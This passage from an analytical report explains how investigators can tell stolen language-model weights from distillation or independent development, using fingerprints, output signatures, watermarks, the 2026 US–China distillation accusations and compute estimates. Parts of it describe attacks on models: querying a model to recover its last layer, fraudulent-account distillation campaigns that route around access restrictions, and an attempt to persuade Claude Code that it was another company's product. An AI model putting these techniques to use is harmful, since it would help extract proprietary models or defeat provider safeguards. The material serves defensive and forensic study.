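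Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 87.8 per cent of the related ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 88. But that limit allows only six false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs, and the team set the threshold using the same pairs. The true false-alarm rate could easily be nearly twice as high, so a ratio of about 50 would be safer.

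Stemma also identified 93.5 per cent of related pairs, at the same false-alarm rate, when the people running a model changed its instructions, asked it to reason step by step or gave it extra documents to read. Four older query-based methods each identified less than 25 per cent. Much of this shortfall came from comparing a base model, which simply continues a text, with versions designed for conversation. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods identified 82 per cent and Stemma identified 90 per cent.

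The test assumes that the rival has not changed its model or service to avoid detection, and that the model can answer multiple-choice questions consistently. The models in the trial had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, and it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models. A very capable model gets few MMLU questions wrong, and some of its apparent mistakes, which other capable models would share, will be errors in the answer key. An owner could reduce this problem by using harder questions of its own and checking them against several strong, unrelated models.

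Like AWM and GhostSpec, Stemma doesn't show which of two related models came first, and two models fine-tuned from the same public model would also match. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

### Output signatures

An output signature comes from the mathematics of a model's last layer. Just before it produces a token, the model has a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer converts this list into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. If g is the hidden state and W is the layer's table of weights, the scores are:

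z = Wg

In one early Llama model, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. The 32,000 scores can't take just any combination of values, because only 4,096 numbers determine them. They always lie in a 4,096-dimensional space inside the 32,000-dimensional one, and W fixes the position of that space. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, so for each token i:

log pᵢ = (Wg)ᵢ − c

Here c is the same for every token. An owner that knows W can use this equation to test a rival:

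1. Send the rival's model a prompt and collect the probabilities of as many next tokens as possible.
2. Look for values of g and c that reproduce all of them with the owner's W.
3. Repeat with other prompts. If the fit is almost exact each time, the rival's last layer is probably the owner's, or a close relative of it.

The test has h + 1 unknowns, which is 4,097 for a model of this width, so the owner needs more than 4,097 probabilities from one prompt. A service that returns only the top 20 can't be tested this way, because almost any last layer can fit 20 probabilities. If a service returned every probability, a single prompt would be enough in principle.

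In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that outsiders could find the size of a model's hidden state by querying it. They used slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores from a Pythia model to determine that its hidden state had 2,048 numbers. For less than $20, they also recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, apart from an unknown transformation of the hidden state. The services they studied did not return full sets of scores, but customers could work them out by adjusting the scores of chosen tokens and observing the results.

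OpenAI and Google made such measurements harder or more expensive after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to them. An owner may now need a rival's consent or a court order to get enough probabilities for a signature test.

The width of the hidden state is weak evidence by itself, because developers working independently tend to choose similar widths. The early Llama model and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights both have a width of 4,096, although different organisations trained them independently. The position of the space is stronger evidence because it depends on the trained weights, so two independent models are extremely unlikely to share it. Reordering or rotating the hidden state doesn't move the space.

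Carlini and colleagues measured the size of the space but didn't test how well its position separates copies from independent models, so their work provides no error rate for this use. Fine-tuning may alter the last layer slightly, and a service may round its probabilities, so a copy might not fit perfectly. The owner would have to learn how close a fit to expect by testing the original against controls, such as fine-tuned versions of it and independent models with the same vocabulary. The test also assumes that the rival kept the original's vocabulary and that its service reports the model's real probabilities.

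### Fingerprints implanted before a theft

An owner can also prepare for a theft by training its model to give unusual responses to particular prompts. It keeps the prompts secret and later tries them on any model it suspects. The method works like a false entry in a telephone directory, but a large model has room for many more entries.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights. That was about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could manage, and the model lost little of its performance on standard tests. They made and inserted the fingerprints as follows:

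1. Generate an ordinary-looking question, so that nothing about it seems suspicious.
2. Rank the possible next tokens by the probability that the unmarked model gives them. Set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability.
3. Choose the response at random from the next three tokens on the list. The result is sensible but uncommon. Asked for Germany's official language, for example, the marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German".
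4. Fine-tune the model to give these responses. Mix in ordinary text, and repeatedly pull the weights back towards their original values, so that the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible.

Earlier methods often used completely random responses. These are even less likely to appear by chance, but training a model to give thousands of them damages it more.

The random choice in the third step limits the rate of false alarms. If the owner drew each response from k possibilities, an independent model can't be expected to match more than 1 in k of them. Suppose the owner tests M fingerprints and claims a match only if more than m responses are right, where m is greater than M/k. Then:

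False-alarm rate ≤ exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ k)²)

With 100 fingerprints, three possibilities for each and a threshold of 60, the rate is below one in a million. The limit holds for any independent model, however its developer trained it, as long as the choices stayed secret.

When the owner presents its evidence, it may have to reveal the fingerprints it used, and it can't safely rely on them again. If each test uses 100 of the 24,576 fingerprints, the full set would last for about 245 tests. Unlike the other query-based tests, fingerprinting can also narrow down how the rival got the model. If the owner puts different fingerprints into the copies it gives to different partners, a match would show which copy leaked.

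An implanted fingerprint can also help settle who owns a model. Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that anyone who can query a model can find natural peculiarities in it and claim them as their own. An owner that deposited its secret list with a trusted third party before the dispute would have better evidence.

Implanted fingerprints help only if they are in the copy that the thief took. If an owner starts fingerprinting its models after a break-in, that protects later copies but can't help trace the one already stolen. The thief may also have taken a checkpoint saved before the fingerprints were added. Unless the owner knows that the stolen file contained the fingerprints, failing to find them in a rival's model is almost no evidence that the rival is innocent.

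Nasery and colleagues found that their fingerprints survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions better than those from earlier methods. A determined adversary may still be able to weaken some fingerprints in a stolen model.

### A quirk that exposed a copy

Some models have a distinctive ability or weakness that works as an unintended fingerprint. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. Other developers soon noticed that its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released earlier that month.

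MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using scans they had labelled themselves and not published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made many of the same mistakes. In June the two Stanford students apologised, and the team withdrew Llama3-V.

General similarities between the two models would have been weak evidence of copying, because both teams said they had built on Meta's Llama 3. The bamboo characters were much stronger evidence. An independent team would have had no access to the scans and no obvious reason to teach its model to read them, and the shared mistakes made coincidence even less likely. Anyone with suitable images could have tested this by querying the models, although in this case they could also compare the code. The students had copied another team's work without credit, but they had not broken into anything,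 because MiniCPM's weights were public.

### When a model names the wrong maker

Users sometimes find that one company's model claims to be another's. This looks like a very revealing quirk, but it has several innocent explanations.

A model asked for its name may repeat it from instructions that the user can't see. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the default instructions that Qwen2.5's software adds when the operator supplies none, which begin "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." An operator could add the same sentence to a different model's instructions or replace it when running a copy of Qwen, so the name in the answer may reveal nothing about the weights.

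The web contains many conversations in which well-known chatbots identify themselves, and a model trained on those pages may repeat a common name when someone asks who made it. Distillation can also pass on the teacher model's name.

A thief has an obvious reason to correct the name a stolen model gives for its developer before releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of stolen models and 20 per cent of independent ones sometimes name the wrong company. A wrong name would then favour theft by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

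Repeated questioning makes a single wrong answer even less informative. If an independent model names the wrong company 2 per cent of the time, someone who asks it 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer. So the owner should report how often the wrong name appears, not just one example.

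## Separating stolen weights from distillation

Distillation can give a rival's model a stronger model's skills, style and mistakes without any theft of weights. The rival sends the stronger model many prompts, keeps the answers it likes, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable. The rival can also use the stronger model to grade the work of its own model, then train on the grades. The rival's model learns some of the stronger model's errors too, because nobody checks every answer.

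Distillation is therefore the main alternative explanation to theft when a rival's model behaves much like the victim's. It is often legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it authorised when a company distils its own models or has a licence that permits it. American companies have also distilled their competitors' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

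A model's behaviour and its weights can come from different developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1. The small models then reasoned step by step in R1's manner. An investigator who compared weights would correctly trace them to Alibaba and Meta, which developed Qwen and Llama, but one who compared reasoning would also be correct in tracing them to DeepSeek.

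### What each route predicts

| Sign | Stolen weights | Distillation | Common training data | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weights | Expected, unless the thief disguised them | Not expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Matching output geometry (the output signature) | Expected, if the last layer is largely unchanged | Not expected from text alone | Not expected | Not expected |
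| Shared style | Likely, though fine-tuning can change it | Likely | Possible | Possible for common habits |
| Shared errors | Very likely | Likely on the subjects the rival asked about | Likely where the data are wrong | Only errors that many models make |
| Similar scores | Very close at first | Close on the skills the rival copied, often lower elsewhere | Possible | Possible |

The first two rows assume that the developers didn't start from the same public model.

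Matching weights and output signatures are good evidence for theft over distillation. Similar style, errors and scores can show that a model isn't independent, but they barely distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled model. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of stolen copies would share most of a list of unusual errors, compared with 60% of distilled models and 2% of independent ones. Finding those shared errors would then give a likelihood ratio for theft of 45 against independent development, but only 1.5 against distillation.

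An accuser who rules out the alternatives to theft one at a time can easily quote the wrong ratio. Suppose the probability of the shared errors is 0.90 if the adversary stole the weights, 0.60 if it distilled the model and 0.02 if it did neither. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an adversary who didn't steal the weights distilled the model instead, the probability of the shared errors without theft is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.194. The ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.194, or about 4.6. If that chance is close to 100 per cent, the ratio is close to 1.5. The multiple-choice test based on shared mistakes has the same limitation, because its false-alarm rate was measured on unrelated models.

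### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 American companies and agencies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distillation. None of these accusations, as published or reported, included a claim that anyone had stolen weights, though commentators often described the alleged distillation as theft. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) treated intrusions and insider theft as separate routes to a company's models.

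In a 12 February memo to the House of Representatives' China committee, OpenAI reported evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get round its access restrictions. This evidence concerns accounts rather than the resulting model. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had said that DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, but FDD describes no test of R1 that would support that claim.

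Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total.

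Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. If Anthropic described its records accurately, this is fairly strong evidence of who sent the prompts, but Anthropic published no logs that an outsider could check.

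There is much less evidence about the resulting models. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could have compared that model with the answers it had sent, but it reported no such comparison. It still wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Account records can show that a company collected the answers, but not how much the answers improved its model. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for export controls, so it had an incentive to make a large estimate.

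The White House followed on 23 April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on prompts designed to expose proprietary information. The memo named no companies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said the finished products only appeared to match American models and cost a fraction as much. Similar scores are among the weakest signs of distillation.

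Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the company blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer might send. A typical account's volume would not have looked suspicious, so the accusation depends on how well Anthropic linked the accounts to one another and to Alibaba. Freifeld mentions no evidence from Alibaba's models.

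### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and requests that switched routes when a provider blocked one.

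The agencies also said which American models had contributed to which Chinese ones, something that traffic alone can't establish. For example, they said Moonshot had used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Published accounts of these claims describe no tests of the Chinese models. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists unusual accounts, heavy use of subscriptions and large volumes of queries as warning signs. The agencies may have had intelligence from inside the companies that they couldn't publish.

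SecureWorld's list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the first V3, released in December 2024, or to R1, released in January 2025. It could have contributed to V3.2, which came out in late 2025, and the list may cover every version sold under those names. Even so, an analyst can't use the list to work out what went into a particular model.

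Moonshot also had little time to train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Fable was one of Anthropic's newest models when the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and Freifeld reports that Anthropic then disabled it worldwide. Moonshot released K3 in July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A company can collect answers and fine-tune on them within weeks, so the claim could be true, but Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before it could query Fable.

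SecureWorld also reports that MiniMax tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax may have wanted training examples without Claude's name in them. If so, a MiniMax model that never calls itself Claude could still have been distilled from Claude.

### Replies from China and the companies

The Chinese government rejected the accusations in general terms. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's Washington embassy called the April memo "pure slander". In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Neither statement addressed the account records.

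None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, and Alibaba hadn't responded to Freifeld. A company may stay silent for legal or political reasons whether or not it is guilty, so its silence is hardly evidence.

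The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web points out that this doesn't mean the government directed them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

### What heavy querying suggests about theft

If a company has gone to great lengths to query a model, it is less likely to have the weights already. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which would have been an odd use of money if it could run that model itself. As an invented example, suppose a company with the weights had a 10 per cent chance of querying the model this heavily, and a company without them had a 40 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio would be 0.25, which would reduce a 5 per cent suspicion of weight theft to about 1.3 per cent. The traffic could still be a cover for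 a theft, or come from a different team than the one holding the weights.

*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from the University of Virginia's national security data institute (NSDPI), judged that DeepSeek had probably succeeded by distilling a strong model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The institute could not determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but thought theft unlikely because there were no secondary signs. However, it also wrote that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. If so, outsiders would see no signs whether or not it had happened, so the lack of signs is little reason to think theft unlikely.

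### Detecting distillation in the student

A provider that keeps logs knows exactly which answers it sent to suspicious accounts, an advantage that the owners of the F-35 files lacked. It could use them to test a rival's finished model:

1. Take a large sample of prompts from the suspicious accounts, along with the answers they received.
2. Have the same version of the model, with the same settings, write a second answer to each prompt. Keep these answers private.
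3. Measure which answer in each pair the rival's model considers more probable.

If the rival didn't train on the answers that went out, its model should prefer them about half the time, because only chance separates them from the private ones. With n pairs, the test statistic is:

z = 2√n × (share preferring the sent answer − 0.5)

With 10,000 independent pairs and a share of 52 per cent, z is 4, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The provider would need the rival's weights or token probabilities, but several of the accused companies have published weights for their main models. A positive result would show that the rival trained on those answers, but not who had opened the accounts, since a reseller can sell the same answers twice.

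Without logs, investigators can look for stylistic habits. NSDPI suggests distilling known models into new ones and looking for traces that pass from teacher to student, which would supply control pairs for distillation. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlapping phrases were unreliable, but students tended to copy their teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If the real teacher is not on the list, an investigator could still get a confident wrong answer. Chatbot text is also common on the web, so a model can acquire the style without its developer querying another model.

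### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A developer can get stronger evidence by marking its model's answers before anyone trains on them. In an ordinary text watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are favoured, and the software chooses those slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text will pick up the same bias. In a 2024 study, Sander and colleagues detected the bias with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked.

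A bias strong enough to reach the student can make the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to reduce that cost by choosing the tokens that would teach the student most about the mark. Since the developer doesn't know what the student will look like, it uses a proxy, which is a model of its own that stands in for the student:

1. Calculate the direction g in which the proxy's weights θ would have to move to make the fingerprint easier to detect.
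2. At each point in an answer, estimate how far training on each possible next token would move the proxy in that direction.
3. Increase the chance of tokens that would move it furthest, while still favouring tokens that make a good answer.

The method relies on a useful shortcut. The effect of training on a token t is roughly proportional to how much more probable t becomes when the proxy's weights move a small distance ε in the direction g:

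Δ(t) ≈ (log p(t; θ + εg) − log p(t; θ)) ÷ ε

The developer can calculate Δ(t) by running two versions of the proxy, without training a student for every token, and then add a multiple of Δ(t) to the teacher's usual score for t.

To test a suspect, the developer counts favoured tokens. If an independent model would choose them a fraction γ of the time, and the suspect chooses k of them out of n, then:

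z = (k − γn) ÷ √(nγ(1 − γ))

When γ is one half, a model that chooses favoured tokens 51 per cent of the time has a z of 2 after 10,000 tokens and 6.3 after 100,000. The formula treats tokens as independent, so the developer should count repeated phrases only once.

The researchers tested the method on school mathematics problems and a collection of conversations. It detected distillation more confidently than earlier watermarks did for the same loss of quality, even when the student's architecture was unknown. In these controlled experiments, the researchers knew what the student had trained on, but a real distiller can mix several teachers' answers, discard some and have another model reword the rest. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some published Chinese research is about evading detection of distillation, so a missing fingerprint doesn't prove that a rival didn't distill.

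SecureWorld reports that the agencies' September advisory recommended that companies change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by varying the style or using a different correct line of reasoning, to make the answers less useful for training. A company could adapt this to help separate stolen weights from distillation by choosing the variations with a secret key and looking for them later in the rival's model. But any ordinary customer it had suspected by mistake would also get altered answers.

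### Knowledge-distillation detection

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) covers cases where nobody marked the teacher's answers. Its method requires the student's weights and the ability to query the teacher, but not the student's training data, because it generates test inputs from the student's weights. It then gives these inputs to both models and measures how closely the student's responses follow the teacher's.

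The researchers tested the method on image classifiers and on models that generate pictures from text. They reported that it improved detection accuracy over the best alternative methods by 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71.2 per cent on ImageNet, two standard image collections, and by 20 per cent for picture generation. These figures compare the method with its competitors and don't give a likelihood ratio. They also don't show how it would perform on a large language model, which may have learned from several teachers and from billions of web pages.

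### Stolen weights used as a private teacher

A thief can use a stolen model privately, without releasing it, as the teacher for a new model that starts from random weights. The victim then faces a distilled model that the thief could make only because of the theft.

| Sign | If the thief trains on the stolen model's text | If he trains on its full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Matching weights | Lost | Lost |
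| Output signature | Lost | Possibly a partial match |
| Correlation with the training order | Probably too weak to detect | Possibly detectable with many queries |
| Secret prompts and responses | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Style, skills and errors | Survive | Survive, probably more strongly |
| Fingerprint added as the owner's service writes | Absent | Absent |

These are predictions from how the tests work, and an owner should check them by distilling its own model in both ways. Access to every token's probability makes the most difference to the output signature. If a student with the same vocabulary reproduced all the teacher's scores over a wide enough range of prompts, its last layer would have to cover the same space as the teacher's. Real students only approximate those scores, so at best the two spaces would partly overlap. An ordinary customer who sees only text, or the top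 few probabilities, couldn't produce even a partial overlap, so finding one would be some evidence of a private teacher.

The correlation with training order is harder to interpret here, because a student isn't independent of its teacher. A very small p-value would still be strong evidence against independence, but the owner would have to test known students to learn how much of the correlation distillation can pass on.

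Secret prompts mostly fail because the thief is unlikely to ask the stolen model those questions, so the student isn't trained on the unusual responses. The fingerprint in the last row is absent because the owner's software adds it while choosing tokens. It isn't in the weights, so a thief who runs the model with his own software gets unmarked answers.

That difference could help an owner that had marked all its public answers for a year. If a rival's new model clearly imitated a version released during that year but carried no mark, the rival might have had its own copy of the teacher. It might instead have trained on the public answers after rewording them or mixing them with a lot of other text. The owner could estimate how often rewording or mixing would remove the mark by trying both on its own student models.

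A lack of suspicious account records is weaker evidence of stolen weights. A thief who can run the stolen model privately doesn't need to query the owner's service, so he leaves no suspicious traffic. But Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests, so a provider can easily miss a distiller who did query its service.

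The best evidence that a rival's model learned from an unreleased model would be a behavior that no customer could have seen. For example, the owner might have corrected an unusual error in an internal version of its model before release. If the rival's model makes that error, and the error appears in no public model or dataset, distillation from the released model can't explain it. The owner would still have to rule out that an employee passed on the internal model's answers without taking its weights.

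## Judging a rival by speed, computing power and capability alone

Some rivals, such as a military laboratory, might never publish a model's weights or let outsiders query it, which leaves investigators nothing to test. They may still know when the model appeared, how well its owner claims it performs and roughly how many chips the owner has. People tend to suspect theft when a rival catches up sooner than they expected, seems to have too little computing power to have built the model, or makes a sudden leap in capability. All three also happen without theft, so investigators need to know how often they do.

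### How quickly followers catch up

Open-weight models are a useful guide to the normal pace, because outsiders can test them and many of their developers are trying to catch up with companies that keep their weights secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it measured the time since the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months.

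The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for hacking and other cyber skills, and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a previous 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Public tests may overstate the ability of open models, because their developers have more opportunity to tune them to the questions. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

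A rival matching a closed model within four months is weak evidence of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with stolen weights has a 60 per cent chance of showing a matching model in that time, and a company without them has a 45 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.3.

An even faster match isn't necessarily suspicious. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and Epoch AI's scores for them are less than a point apart. Both companies were already near the front, and a match within two weeks would be more surprising from a company that had been a year behind. If such a company had a 15 per cent chance of managing it with stolen weights and a 1 per cent chance without them, the likelihood ratio in favour of theft would be 15.

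It can be easier to use dates to rule out that copied material contributed to a product than to prove that it did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, alarmed American officials that month because it came so close to the leading American models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios of the White House said the government had evidence of distillation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI linked Moonshot to a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, but said Moonshot had not hacked its systems. The campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI described a peak on 24 and 25 July. Answers collected at that peak can't have helped train the version of K3 already released.

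### How much computing power a follower needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the number needed falls R-fold a year, a follower that trains its model t months after the leader can expect to need less by this factor:

Reduction = R^(t ÷ 12)

Estimates of R vary a great deal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training calculations F and on a number b that measures how efficient the training methods were:

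C = k ln F + b

Estimates of k, the benefit of extra computing power, came from families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, and averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the calculations needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor, R, of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But k differed between the Llama families, and the plausible range for R was 1 to 50.

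*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The analysis tracks the least computing power that any developer had yet used to reach each of several capability levels. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in a weighted average. The analysis also cites a 3-fold estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covered only the main round of training.

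| Yearly fall in calculations needed | Source | Reduction after 4 months | After 7 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 paper, cited by MIRI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 3.9 | 11 | 60 |

Suppose a leader used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and a rival matches it four months later. An analyst believes the rival has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which together could do about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 60 days. If the computing needed to match a model falls 3-fold a year, the rival needed 4.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice what it seems to have had. At the 6-fold rate it needed 3.3 × 10²⁵, still more than it seems to have had. At the 60-fold rate it needed only 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is within its estimated capacity.

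The apparent shortage could also come from a bad estimate of the rival's chips. If the rival had rented another 10,000 chips, or trained for 120 days instead of 60, it would have had almost enough computing power even at the 3-fold rate. It might also have started from an open-weight model and needed computing power only for the further training.

MIRI's rates are closer to what an analyst needs, because they measure how much less computing power followers need each year to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Followers benefit from knowing that the level is possible, and sometimes from distillation. But the rates for individual levels of capability ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a reason to distrust any single average. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result in *Catch-Up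 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Removing them lowered the weighted average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests.

Overall, MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold. At 200-fold, a follower four months behind would need about a sixth of the leader's computing power. A follower that matches the leader with what seems to be half the computing power is therefore unremarkable. If it seems to have only a fiftieth, and the analyst trusts the count of its chips, the case for outside help is much stronger, though that help could be distillation or a public model.

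### Leaps with no intermediate models

A rival that steals a leading model can go straight from mediocre models to an excellent one. But companies also make large leaps when nobody is ahead of them to steal from. AISI reports that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

New companies with enough money can also catch up with the leading developers quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Heavy spending on chips is enough to explain xAI's rise.

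Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the test falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. At the average rate, even a test that never missed a real acceleration would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. The simulations covered the whole industry, and false alarms would probably be more common for a single company because it has few releases.

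That ratio applies to whether progress accelerated, which would not by itself show theft. On real data, Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress at the frontier nearly doubled starting around April 2024. That was several months before the first reasoning models came out, so even a real acceleration may have no obvious cause.

A missing intermediate model may be one that the company built but didn't release. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and a secretive rival has at least as much reason to do so.

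### What people inferred from DeepSeek's costs

The reaction to DeepSeek in early 2025 is a good test of this kind of reasoning. In December 2024 the company reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours for about $5.6 million. It used the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. In January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

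Others concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful chip, and couldn't admit it because of export controls. OpenAI said it had signs of distillation.

Anyone could have checked whether the reported computing power was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, or 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. Over the reported 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion calculations a second per chip, an ordinary rate that is about a third of the H800's maximum at the usual precision. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, its chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed.

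The saving was not extraordinary either. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 6.4 times as many as V3. Even at the 3-fold yearly rate, the computation needed would fall 7-fold in that time. V3 was somewhat more capable than GPT-4, so the real improvement was larger. Adjusting for this with the average k that Ho and colleagues found gives roughly 8-fold a year, which is fast but well within their range.

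The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with American companies' entire budgets. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions that Nvidia could sell to China. Wang may therefore have been roughly right about the number of chips, but DeepSeek did not need them all to train V3. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

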